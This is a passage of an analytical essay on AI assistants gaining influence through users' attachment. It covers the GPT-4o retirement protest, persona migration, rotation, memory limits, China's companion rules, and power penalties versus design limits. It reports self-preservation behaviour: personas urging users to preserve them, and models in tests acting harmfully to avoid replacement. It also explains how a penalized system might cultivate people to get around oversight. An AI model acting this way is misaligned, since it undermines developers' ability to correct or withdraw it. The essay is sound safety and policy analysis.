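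The same events can also be read as loyalty to an AI system changing a decision to shut it down. VentureBeat describes a "loyalty loop" in which training rewarded replies that pleased users, those users then used the model more, and heavy users became more likely to defend it. A member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as Roon called the model "insufficiently aligned" and, according to VentureBeat, saw the campaign to save it as evidence of the problem.

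This second reading requires only users who are fond of the model and a company that responds to its customers, with no planning by the model. A model trained to support whatever its users want will help an upset user write a petition against its retirement, whether or not it aims to survive. Selection could strengthen the effect. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of how users reacted to the switch, argues that attachment makes a model harder to discontinue, so providers may keep old models longer. If companies do this repeatedly, the models that stay in service will tend to be the ones people are attached to.

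The two readings overlap, because satisfied customers are part of an influence reserve too. People who had never used GPT-4o had little reason to protest, so nearly all of the protest depended on people having used the model before. The readings differ mainly in what they recommend. Restoring a popular product is good customer service, but a decision about whether a model is safe should not depend on how many people love it.

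The protest probably kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. Giving way was fairly easy for OpenAI, which had to keep serving one more model and offered it to developers throughout. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether users could stop a withdrawal that a company considered urgent. Restoring GPT-4o did raise a safety concern, though, because OpenAI counted GPT-5's lower level of unhealthy emotional reliance as an improvement. OpenAI partly addressed this by sending sensitive conversations to other models.

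### Carrying a persona to another model

People can also undo a replacement by moving the persona to another company's assistant. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), an interview study, found that users did this by copying over saved memories and custom instructions. One participant said that, after moving from ChatGPT to Grok, a companion still said the same things, though "maybe a little less poetic". Many said that the companion had encouraged the move. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) reports similar rebuilding after closures in China.

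*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a more unusual group of users, found by searching Reddit, who had begun posting on behalf of an AI persona, often with mystical themes. Most cases seemed to have started with GPT-4o in spring 2025. Some users campaigned for AI rights, and many wrote documents describing the persona, often at the AI's suggestion, so that it could continue on another model. Most large models could keep such a persona going once a user introduced it.

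Lopez saw this activity decline from August 2025, when many people returned to their earlier interests, and thinks the withdrawal of GPT-4o was the likely cause. If so, retiring a model can reduce people's loyalty to it. But paying users regained access to GPT-4o within days, so something else may have contributed.

Her method cannot show how common any of this is. She looked through hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts by hand and selected those that fitted a pattern. She found few full transcripts and had to infer from public posts what was happening in private conversations. A commenter objected that the essay said too little about what the users believed. People who think a sentient being is in trouble may help it out of ordinary altruism, the commenter argued, and there is no need to compare this to infection by a parasite. Whether their behavior is described as altruism or infection,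 the users did things for an AI system that they would not otherwise have done.

*Persona Parasitology*, a response to Lopez, argues that what spreads is a pattern of ideas and text, and that the persona is closer to a symptom. If so, a persona can be friendly and sincere while the pattern behind it spreads by getting people to copy it. The essay suggests adjusting how readily models adopt personas that users supply. If models adopted them less readily, rotation would be more effective, because a successor that didn't take on the old character would interrupt the pattern's spread. This would also frustrate novelists and people who enjoy role-play, and the essay warns against removing all personality from models.

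Moving a persona to another model does not satisfy everyone. The Guardian's *OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot* (2026) reports that users could reproduce their companions' memories and quirks on other models, but that these users said nothing compared to GPT-4o. Lai found few stories of migration in the first days of the protest. No study has counted how many people moved a companion successfully, or examined whether they would do as much for it after the move as before.

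### Rotating officials to prevent bribery

Organisations have long rotated staff to stop them from becoming too close to the people they deal with. The anti-corruption organisation U4 reports that customs administrations move officers between offices at regular intervals. After the German government ordered regular rotation in sensitive posts in 1998, Abbink tested the idea in a laboratory in *Staff Rotation* (1999) and published the results in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

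In each of 30 rounds, a participant playing a firm could offer a bribe of up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, to another playing an official. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers, and an official who accepted received three times the bribe. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Each accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% risk that both players would be disqualified and lose everything they had earned.

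An official who accepted a bribe of 6 talers would finish the round with 48 talers by returning the favour, or 54 by keeping the money and deciding honestly. The official therefore earns more by cheating the firm if the two never meet again, but cooperating might bring more bribes if they meet every round.

Abbink had 54 people play a bribery game with randomly changing partners and compared them with 36 people who had played in fixed pairs in an earlier experiment. With changing partners, the average bribe offered was 44% lower (1.65 talers rather than 2.93), and the share of corrupt decisions was two-thirds lower (14.3% rather than 43.3%). Officials were also less likely to return the favour when they received an offer.

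Later experiments support the second effect more consistently than the first. Bühren's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (2020) found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they dealt with strangers. German firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer corrupt decisions. None of these games shows how large the effect would be in a real office, and Abbink's game leaves out the costs of training new officials and losing experienced ones.

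### Why a new instance is not a new official

Rotation works on officials because the replacement is a different person. If a firm has been bribing an official, the new one has made it no promises, doesn't know what it did for the last one, and may refuse its next bribe. But a new instance of the same model has the same weights and so the same tendencies. If the software also passes on the stored notes, the new instance has the history as well.

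Abbink's firms and officials cooperated because each expected something in return, and rotation removed that expectation. But someone who trusts or loves an assistant may not expect anything in return, and may go on trusting whichever model appears under its name.

A developer or employer would have to change the model and the persona together, and withhold the old assistant's notes from the new one, to get closer to Abbink's conditions. An employer could alternate between assistants from two companies, so that the administrator's goodwill towards the invoice agent would be no reason to favour its successor. This would also give staff a second source of advice. It would do less to limit trust in AI assistants generally, which could grow as people found one after another helpful.

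### Sudden and scheduled endings

Advance notice seems to make the end of a relationship with an AI easier to bear. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their feelings of loss, especially if they were strongly attached. The paper's own study covers 30 disruptions between February 2023 and May 2026, in which 19 platforms changed or ended people's relationships with an AI. When a disruption began, posts in the related Reddit communities expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts. Several of these responses were worse when the change removed more of what sustained the relationship, or when the platform gave less help with the transition.

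These results describe communities rather than individual users. The study by Do and colleagues also included a disruption only if it had already drawn a documented negative reaction or if people had lost their companion completely, so the average effect of changing a model is probably smaller than the results suggest.

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o without warning, then reversed the decision. It announced the second withdrawal two weeks ahead and carried it out. The notice may have helped, but by then far fewer people were using the model and OpenAI had made its successors warmer. Notice also gives people time to organise, and signatures on the main petition passed 20,000 after the January announcement.

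Platformer argued in 2025 that people deserve at least several months to move to a new model. OpenAI now promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models and three months' notice for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline. It announced in October 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o's remaining text versions from its developer service in January 2027. ChatGPT users, who included the people most attached to GPT-4o, had only two weeks' notice.

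Anthropic has concentrated on making retirement less final. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it and records its preferences, without promising to act on them. Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users who had come to value particular models, and the company published a trial support page. Anthropic's reasoning is partly about safety, because in tests using fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object.

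Keeping a retired model's weights may make its retirement feel less like a death, and it lets a company correct a mistake. It also means the model can still be brought back, so people always have something to campaign for. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 but left it available to all paying users. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and staff loved it, and has not promised to do the same for other models. It also gave Opus 3 a newsletter for publishing essays, so the retired model still has an audience. These steps are kind to the people who would miss Opus 3, but they make a model's continued availability depend partly on people's affection for it.

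A developer could avoid this by setting the retirement date when it releases a model and applying the same rules to every model. Users would know from the start that the arrangement was temporary, and protests would have less effect on the decision. How much this reduced the reserve would depend on how much loyalty passed to each successor. In the earlier example, the group of people who would take an assistant's side levelled off at 400. If the developer replaced the model every year and no loyalty carried over, the group would peak at about 184. Over repeated replacements, the peak would rise to about 252 if half the loyalty carried over and to about 324 if four-fifths did.

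No one has measured the real share, and new attachments can form quickly. In November 2026, nine months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that users were mourning GPT-5.6 and calling its replacement inferior.

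## What the limits cost users

Limits can make an assistant less useful and prevent people from having a relationship they want with it. The loss of usefulness is easier to estimate because it depends mainly on what the assistant needs to know for a particular job.

### Memory of the work and memory of the person

An assistant that spends three months helping a firm move its accounts to new software needs memory of the work, such as which files it has converted, which methods failed and what the client decided in the first week. It doesn't need to know that the accountant is getting divorced. That is memory of the person, which includes anything about someone's history, feelings and relationships that an assistant could carry from one task to another.

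| Task | Memory of the work | Memory of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Long software project | Files, decisions, failed attempts | Little beyond preferred formats |
| Maths tutoring | Topics covered, recurring mistakes | Little beyond the pupil's pace and interests |
| Managing a long illness | Medicines, test results, appointments | Symptoms, worries, who helps at home |
| Support with stress | Exercises already tried | What happened, and what helped |
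| Companionship | Almost none | The shared history itself |

If an assistant cleared only what it remembers about people, a programmer would lose very little, but someone who wants a companion would lose most of what they want from it. Helping someone who is ill is a harder case, because the work is about that person's body and circumstances.

If an assistant has no memory, a user who spends three minutes a day explaining the same background loses about 18 hours a year. Users can replace some of the lost memory by keeping a page of notes and pasting it in, which also lets them decide what the assistant sees. This works less well for a child, or for someone too ill or distressed to keep notes.

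### How much continuity helps

Memory did little to make an assistant seem more useful in trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Google DeepMind. But both used short conversations on set topics, in which an assistant could do well without remembering much.

Continuity should matter more to someone dealing with stress over several weeks. In *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), 60 adults talked every other day for four weeks with a chatbot that suggested exercises from dialectical behaviour therapy, such as paced breathing. Half the participants wore a ring that recorded their sleep, heart rate and activity. Their chatbot received a summary of earlier conversations and a description of how the previous day differed from their normal. The other participants' chatbot received only a shorter summary.

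Average scores on a 40-point stress questionnaire fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the group with rings and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group, but the difference between the groups was not significant. The researchers did not assign people at random, and the ring group started out more stressed, so some of its larger fall may have been a return to normal. People with rings praised tailored replies about three times as often (44% against 14%), but both groups rated the chatbot's recommendations about the same.

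Both chatbots had a memory, so the study cannot show what users would lose without one. But the chatbot without ring data barely used its memory, recalling an earlier technique in 2.1% of sessions and an earlier event in 0.5%. About a quarter of each group complained that their chatbot forgot earlier conversations. A memory that is used so little still exposes users to most of the privacy risk while giving them few of the benefits.

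*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people using an emotional-support companion that drew on earlier conversations and corrections. Over 14 days and 1,093 sessions, participants rated its help increasingly highly and wrote shorter messages. Memory may have spared them some explanation, but they may also have become used to the companion, and the study had no comparison group, so it could not separate these explanations. Some of the benefits did not need a long memory. For example, when one participant blamed themselves for achieving too little, the companion listed what they had already done that day.

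Continuity is plausibly valuable in emotional support, but the evidence is similarly incomplete. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials in which AI support reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term but had no significant long-term effect. Personalised systems had larger effects, but they may also have been better in other ways. The value of continuity is clearer for long projects, because an assistant that loses its record of the work has to redo some of it.

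### Memories that users don't want

A memory limit removes some recall that users don't want anyway. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight people about what their AI companions remembered. One was pleased when her companion asked whether the jasmine from last time had dried. But when another wanted an iced drink, the companion kept repeating an old preference for avoiding anything cold. In one role-play, a character abandoned a life-or-death conflict to comfort the user about a remembered fear of thunder.

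Several participants wanted to inspect, correct or delete what a companion remembered. One wanted it to ask before using a memory, and thought a week was long enough for it to remember a passing mood. This person would lose nothing if a limit required the companion to delete its memories of old moods.

Guo and colleagues wrote instructions telling a model to decide, for each memory, whether to ignore it, let it shape the reply silently, mention it or ask first. Two AI judges compared 400 pairs of replies and preferred those written with the new instructions, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. No human users rated the replies.

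Holding back could also make a reply worse. In one test, a user who was sleeping badly asked for help understanding why, but mentioned only "that thing". The model had notes about a delayed team project and a lease renewal, both of which had disturbed the user's sleep before. With simpler instructions, it named both and asked which one the user meant, but with the new instructions it said it couldn't guess. An assistant with no memory could only have given the second, less helpful reply.

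### Two arguments from autonomy

Usefulness is not the only thing at stake, since people may want a companion even if it doesn't improve their lives by any measure. Autonomy, or control over one's own life, supports both sides of this dispute. It can mean the freedom to choose one's tools and relationships, which gives an argument against the limits:

1. Competent adults may choose their own tools and relationships, even unwisely, if they understand the choice and do not seriously harm others.
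2. Some competent adults understand what an AI companion is and want a lasting one.
3. Having such a companion does not seriously harm others.
4. Therefore, nobody should prevent these adults from having one.

Autonomy can also mean not being at someone else's mercy, the republican idea of freedom that Oberman uses. This gives an argument for the limits:

1. People are less free when someone else can interfere at will in important parts of their lives, even if that person never does.
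2. Whoever controls an AI companion can change it, withdraw it or use it to influence the person attached to it.
3. The more someone depends on the companion, the more of their life is open to this interference.
4. Therefore, limits that keep dependence low protect people's freedom.

A 55-year-old translator, for example, might want an AI companion that will remember her for the next twenty years. She lives alone, sees her friends every week, has read the research on attachment, and knows that the companion is a program the company could change.

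The argument against limits fits her well, but its claim about harm to others is questionable. Her loyalty would add to the AI's accumulated influence, and if the company had to withdraw an unsafe model, her protest would add to the pressure to keep it. One more protester makes little difference, but a small contribution to a large harm can still justify a restriction, as when governments restrict individual drivers to protect everyone's air. However, a company can reduce this harm without taking away her companion by committing in advance to withdraw unsafe models whatever their users say.

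The argument for limits is right that a company has power over a user who is attached to its AI companion, but reducing her attachment is only one way to weaken that power. The law could also forbid the company from using the companion to sell her things or win her political support, require long notice before major changes, and let her take the companion's memory elsewhere. A limit she cannot refuse would also put part of her life under someone else's control, although a regulator has to answer to courts and voters in a way that a company does not.

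Restrictions on an AI companion's conduct are easier to justify than restrictions on a user's choice to have one, because she can hardly agree in advance to deception she won't recognise. She may enjoy hearing that the companion misses her, as part of a fiction she understands. A developer could allow this at her request but still forbid the companion from using such claims to stop her from cancelling her subscription.

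### Choosing AI support, and coming to prefer it

Her choice would carry less weight if using AI had caused her preference. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how choice affects people's experience of AI support and how that experience affects later choices. In two experiments, people recalled an emotional event and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with a stranger who was also taking part. The researchers then assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the analysis covers 944 people who talked about their own event.

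People who chose AI and got it rated the conversation higher for empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction than people who talked with a human. People who wanted a human but got AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who talked with a human, but did not rate the conversation significantly higher for empathy or enjoyment. An automated analysis found the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference seems to come from how people received the replies.

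This result is a reason to respect the translator's choice, since a rule that sent her to a stranger instead would probably give her a worse experience. It also counts against a clinic that replaces its counsellors with a chatbot for everyone. However, the human listeners in the experiments were untrained strangers, so the results are weak evidence of how AI compares with a friend or a therapist.

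After talking with AI, 70.1% of people said they would choose AI next time, barely more than the 68% or so who had chosen it at the start. Among people who had talked with a human, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Shi and colleagues conclude that experience with AI makes people more likely to choose it again, but most of the gap between the groups came from people moving towards human support after trying it. They had found the stranger they talked with much less judgemental than they expected.

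Shi and colleagues also report new results from the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, which provide better evidence of a shift towards AI. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human, and they could say yes to both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
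|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The open-ended group, whose members could talk about anything, is the closest to ordinary use. An automated classifier labelled only about 10% of their conversations as emotional support, but they still became more willing to discuss personal issues with AI. Their willingness to choose a human fell, though not significantly more than in the non-personal group. All these figures come from stated preferences, so they don't show whether anyone confided less in other people.

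A preference that changes with experience can still be a person's own. After trying AI support, people in the experiments found it more supportive than they had expected, and they may simply have learned something. The translator would have more reason to doubt her preference if it came from flattery designed to keep her subscribed. In the four-week trial, people whose AI expressed more affection were more likely to prefer AI afterwards, although the affection may not have caused the preference. A developer could help her by asking whether she wants a lasting relationship before one forms, and again later.

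### China's rules and the companions that closed

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published national rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules took effect on 15 July. They exclude services such as work assistants, customer service and education if these do not involve such interaction.

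According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers in China may not offer virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other services of this type. Adults may still have virtual partners, but providers may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence, damage users' real relationships or design a service to replace social interaction.

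Providers must also make it easy to leave a conversation, intervene if a user's life is in danger and, where possible, give notice before closing a service. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, adds that providers must remind people about their use after two continuous hours. Unlike New York's law and the European proposal, the rules as Latham & Watkins summarise them do not limit what a chatbot may remember, but they do require companies to let users copy and delete their chat histories.

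As 郭 (2026) reports in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, the rules encourage AI companionship for older people and support for groups with special needs. The government evidently thinks the benefits to these users can outweigh the risk of dependence.

Several large services removed much more than the rules prohibit. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen had let people create chatbots, known as agents, with their own roles and personalities. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, ten days before the rules took effect, that both companies were withdrawing these agents. Xinhua also lists Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao, among the platforms that suspended their agent features.

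Doubao's notice attributed the change to a product adjustment. But *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (崔, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, quotes a computer scientist who linked the removals to agents' long-term memory and assigned roles, which can sustain an emotional relationship. He also said that the rules don't cover agents built for tasks. The companies probably found it easier to remove the whole feature than to check every user-made character.

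Users lost characters they had built and, in some cases, loved. In *China Bans AI Companion Bots, Millions Bid Farewell to Virtual Partners*, Curl (2026) quotes one user who wrote, "I can't accept that my AI lover will leave me forever." The headline is misleading, since the rules ban virtual partners only for minors. Adults lost theirs because companies withdrew the feature.

Vague rules make such withdrawals more likely. A company can check whether a companion has told someone to stop seeing friends, but it is much harder to tell when the companion is excessively agreeable. Fines under the rules reach only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a company to stop the service. A more precise rule would let companies keep offering companions to adults with less risk of breaking the law.

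The closures also show how little control adults had over relationships that mattered to them. A right to copy the chat history preserves a record but doesn't keep the character running. Zhang (2026), in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should also look for ways to support people who seek comfort from AI. Without such support, some will look for another companion. After earlier closures in China, users rebuilt theirs on other services.

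### Ways to lower the cost

Governments can reduce the burden on adults by applying the strictest rules only to minors, as China and New York do. This protects children and leaves most adults free to choose, although adults may have to prove their age. But it does little to limit the influence reserve, because adults have most of the votes, money and passwords that an AI system could use through them.

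董 and 汪 (2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*) criticise the Chinese rules for relying on a single standard of vulnerability, and suggest considering people's mental state as well. This could protect adults at particular risk. But providers would have to assess users' mental health, and might then deny companionship to someone because they were distressed. Offering these users extra help would take less away from them than denying them companionship.

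Opt-in memory keeps personal memory off until someone turns it on. This would limit what assistants know about people who keep the default, but those who most want a bond would probably turn memory on, so the default would restrict few of them. That may matter little, because memory added little to closeness in the trials. The assistant should not be allowed to argue for turning memory on, since it could then talk people out of the limit.

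A developer could also separate memory by task, so that an assistant helping a user program remembers their code but not what they said about their marriage. The assistant would still be nearly as useful on long projects, and the invoice agent could not use a network administrator's private troubles to win a favour at work. People could still become attached to an assistant in open-ended conversations, as the four-week trial suggests.

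Finally, users could own the memory by keeping it in a file that they can edit and give to any provider. Users in China have a right to copy their chat histories, which is a step towards this, but a copy is useful elsewhere only if another company's assistant can read it. A law professor interviewed in 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026) cautions that "data belongs to the user" is legally imprecise. People have rights over their personal information, but a company may keep model parameters and properly anonymised data that it produced lawfully, so moving the file would not remove everything the company had learned.

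Portable memory would make it easier to leave a provider and give people less practical reason to oppose a model's retirement. But it would not make anyone less attached to a persona, and it could help users recreate that persona on another model, as some GPT-4o users did. This would weaken rotation as a limit.

A provider could accept facts and project notes from another service but refuse instructions for recreating a character. The programmer would lose almost nothing, but the translator would lose the continuity she wanted most. For her, the rule would limit influence only by restoring much of the burden that portable memory was supposed to remove.

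## Whether limits or measurement better complement a power penalty

A developer who already uses a power penalty could deal with the influence it misses in two ways. The developer could estimate that influence and add it to the penalty, or leave the penalty alone and limit how the assistant gains influence. The argument for limits runs as follows:

1. A power penalty misses most of the influence that a system holds through people.
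2. Nobody can measure that influence well enough to penalise it.
3. Design limits slow its growth without measuring it.
4. The limits cost users an acceptable amount.
5. Therefore, limits complement a power penalty better than measurement does.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose each unit of power is worth 1 to an AI system, whether the system holds it directly or through people. The power penalty has a weight of 2. It counts all direct power but only a fifth of the influence held in people. Cultivating a unit of influence costs the system 0.3 in lost usefulness. Gaining one unit then changes its score by:

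direct power: 1 − 2 × 1 = −1

cultivated influence: 1 − 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = +0.3

The penalty deters the system from taking power directly, but the system still gains by cultivating influence. The developer can remove that gain by raising the penalty weight above 3.5, the counted share above 0.35 or the cost of cultivation above 0.6. The table shows a value just beyond each threshold.

| Change | One unit of direct power | One unit of cultivated influence |
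|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | +0.3 |
| Penalty weight of 4 | −3 | −0.1 |
| Counted share of 0.4 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Cultivation cost of 0.7 | −1 | −0.1 |

Raising the penalty's weight requires no new measurement, but it makes the system give up direct power that it needs for its work. Suppose access to a database is worth 3 to a task, and the system gains 1 by taking the access when the weight is 2 but loses 1 when the weight is 4. At the higher weight, it would still gain 1.9 by cultivating an employee who would use the database on its behalf, so influencing people becomes the only way to do the job at a net gain.

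Raising the counted share requires an estimate of people's loyalty, and the penalty would then fall on honestly earned trust too. An average share can also mislead. Suppose the penalty counts 70% of users' willingness to sign petitions but only 10% of their willingness to share passwords. If the system holds equal amounts of each, the average is 40%, above the threshold. But each unit of willingness to share passwords still gains the system 0.5 after the penalty, so the system would concentrate on password sharing.

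Design limits work mainly by making people's loyalty harder to cultivate. An assistant that may not flatter people or claim to need them has to win their loyalty by slower means. In this example, the limits would have to double the effort required, but the experiments on memory and warmth did not estimate how much any limit increases it. The limits also harm users who wanted the memory or the warmth.

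The illustration assumes that the system responds to its score. A system can also gain influence by accident, and changing its incentives would not prevent that, though restricting its conduct might.

### How well the premises hold

A penalty with a perfect model of people would count everything they would do for the system, so the first premise is a claim about practice. It is sound for the penalties researchers have built, which have no such model, but nobody knows whether those penalties count a fifth of what people would do or some other share.

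How accurately influence must be measured depends on what the measurement is for. A penalty can work with a rough estimate, provided the estimate isn't too low. Naiff and Goel argue that, for impact measures generally, overestimating an action's impact makes the system less capable but keeps it cautious. A developer could therefore penalise every sign of growing attachment heavily. But training could then teach the assistant to hide the signs, and it would also penalise good advice more. Auditors who keep their results out of training largely avoid both problems. The second premise is therefore a much stronger objection to penalties than to audits.

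The third premise is true of some limits but doubtful for others. An influence cap provably limits what someone can lose by deferring to an adviser, but removing an assistant's memory made little difference to how close people felt to it. The premise is also true only of day-to-day operation. A limit can run for years without anyone measuring influence, but finding out whether it works requires measurement.

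The limits vary just as much in what users lose. Users lose almost nothing if an assistant is banned from campaigning against its own retirement, while people who want a lasting companion lose most of what they value under a strict memory limit.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if a developer had to choose between limits and measurement. Economists have studied when each works better and when to use both.

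### Work that nobody can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines employers who can measure only part of a job. For instance, a bonus for test results may lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover. In one of the paper's models, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is courteous and careful. If courtesy and care are essential, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, even when the builder is indifferent to financial risk.

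A power penalty resembles the bonus. It gives the system a strong reason to avoid direct power, which the developer can measure, and so makes influence over people more attractive by comparison. Weakening the penalty would reduce the imbalance, but the system might then take direct power again. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that employers can instead restrict the competing activity. They describe constraints as substitutes for performance incentives, and find that employers should use more constraints when performance is harder to measure.

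In an invented example of such a restriction, an employee's work is worth 10 an hour to the firm, which can measure it only roughly and so pays a bonus of 2 an hour. Phoning home is worth 20 to the employee for the first hour and nothing after that. Trading shares is worth 30 for the first hour and 3 for each further hour. Without a restriction, the employee would phone for one hour, which is worth more than the lost work. But they would trade for the whole eight-hour day, because each further hour of trading is worth more to them than the bonus. That day of trading would be worth 51 to the employee and cost the firm 80. The firm should therefore allow the calls and ban the trading, even though trading is worth more to the employee for any given amount of time. If the firm could measure the work well enough to pay 4 an hour, the employee would stop trading after one hour and the ban would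 be unnecessary.

A developer might likewise ban something that users value. A little personal warmth may help someone more than a well-formatted document, but an assistant that gains from warmth will tend to supply too much of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that an employer can ban an activity more easily than ration it. An office can enforce a ban on personal calls more easily than a rule allowing them for 2% of the working day. By the same reasoning, limits suit conduct that a developer can forbid outright, such as telling users that the assistant needs them.

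The theory supports limits less strongly when the same activity does both good and harm. Remembering a patient's symptoms improves the advice and also builds trust, so a ban on remembering them would lose both. The comparison with employees is also imperfect, because an employee who stops trading has more time for work, while an assistant can be helpful and flattering in the same sentence. A ban on flattery may therefore not make the assistant more helpful.

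*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this branch of economics to AI, arguing that designers should expect any reward they specify to leave something out, as contracts do. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training. They prove that a system trained on an incomplete evaluation puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluation doesn't cover, unless the system fully shares the developer's aims. Giving the system more tools makes this worse, because the number of combinations to test grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. Adding an estimate of influence to a power penalty would make the evaluation cover more, but the system could still gain from any kind of influence the estimate left out.

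Wang and Huang describe wider evaluation and better internalised goals as complements, but their inequality implies that wider evaluation becomes less valuable as the system's own goals improve. This is also more plausible, since a system with no interest in influence would need neither a better penalty nor much of a limit on cultivation.

### Prices and quantities

A penalty puts a price on influence, while a ceiling restricts its quantity. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, compared the two for a planner who wants something such as cleaner air but is unsure what it will cost to produce. If the planner sets a price, producers adjust to their true costs, but the planner cannot be sure how clean the air will be. If the planner sets a quantity, the result is certain but may cost far more than it is worth. The advantage of the price is approximately

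Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

Here σ² is the variance that represents the planner's uncertainty about the cost of one more unit. C″ is how fast that cost rises as output grows. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes as output grows, and it is negative because each additional unit adds less benefit. The price is the better instrument when Δ is positive, and the quantity is better when Δ is negative.

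For an AI assistant, reducing influence is the equivalent of cleaning the air. The benefit is the harm avoided, and the cost is the usefulness that people lose. If σ² and C″ are both 1, a B″ of −0.5 gives a Δ of +0.25, so a penalty does better, while a B″ of −3 gives a Δ of −1, so a ceiling does better. A penalty therefore suits harm that grows in proportion to influence, while a ceiling suits harm that rises sharply beyond some point, such as when an unsafe model has enough defenders to stop a company from withdrawing it. If nobody knows where that point lies, the expected harm rises more gradually and the case for a ceiling weakens.

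Differences between users also favour a penalty. A limit may do little harm to programmers and a great deal to people with AI companions, and a penalty allows for such differences, which a ceiling fixed in advance may not. If B″ is −3 and the costs vary independently between groups of users, Weitzman's extended formula gives a tie between the two methods with three groups, while with ten the penalty has an advantage of 0.35. If all the groups' costs rise and fall together, the number of groups makes no difference. The original rule can also guide several regulators whose decisions affect one another. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) found this for pollution when the regulators' uncertainties are independent.

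All these results assume that the planner can measure the quantity, and nobody can reliably measure loyalty. Weitzman notes in a 1974 footnote that it may be impossible to record how much pollution seeps from an open-pit mine, but fairly easy to check whether the mine has adopted a given anti-pollution technology. This remark fits AI assistants better than his formula does, because most design limits resemble that technology. Deleting notes or banning claims of need restricts the means by which influence grows, not the amount of it. Such a restriction can be the better choice even where the formula favours a price, provided that it works. An influence cap does limit the amount, so it has the same measurement problem as a penalty unless it simply rations consultations.

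Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator who knows the average harm from each unit of consumption but not which people cause the most. The regulator may use any schedule of prices and wants the best result in the worst case. Kang proves that the best policy is a ceiling on what each person may consume. A tax mainly deters people who don't much want the product, while the keenest keep buying, and they may do the most harm. The United States sets such a ceiling on each person's monthly purchases of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that people use to make methamphetamine.

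A uniform tax can be better if the regulator knows that the keenest consumers do less harm than others. The opposite seems more likely with AI companions, since the people who want one most may also be the most willing to act on its behalf. That favours a ceiling. But Kang assumes the regulator can see how much each person consumes, so the result supports a limit on hours of use more directly than a limit on attachment.

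### Objections to limits

Enforcing a limit also requires measurement. An auditor has to check that an assistant did not use last month's notes or tell a user "I need you". But the assistant's conduct leaves a record, whereas loyalty may stay hidden until a crisis. Kang cites Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that governments use quantity restrictions partly because violations are easier to detect. If one reply in 1,000 broke a rule, an auditor who read 3,000 random replies would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. The auditor would still have to recognise it, which is hard when a rule requires judgement, as OpenAI's standard for emotional reliance does. Rules that a computer can check, such as a ban on retrieving old notes, avoid this difficulty.

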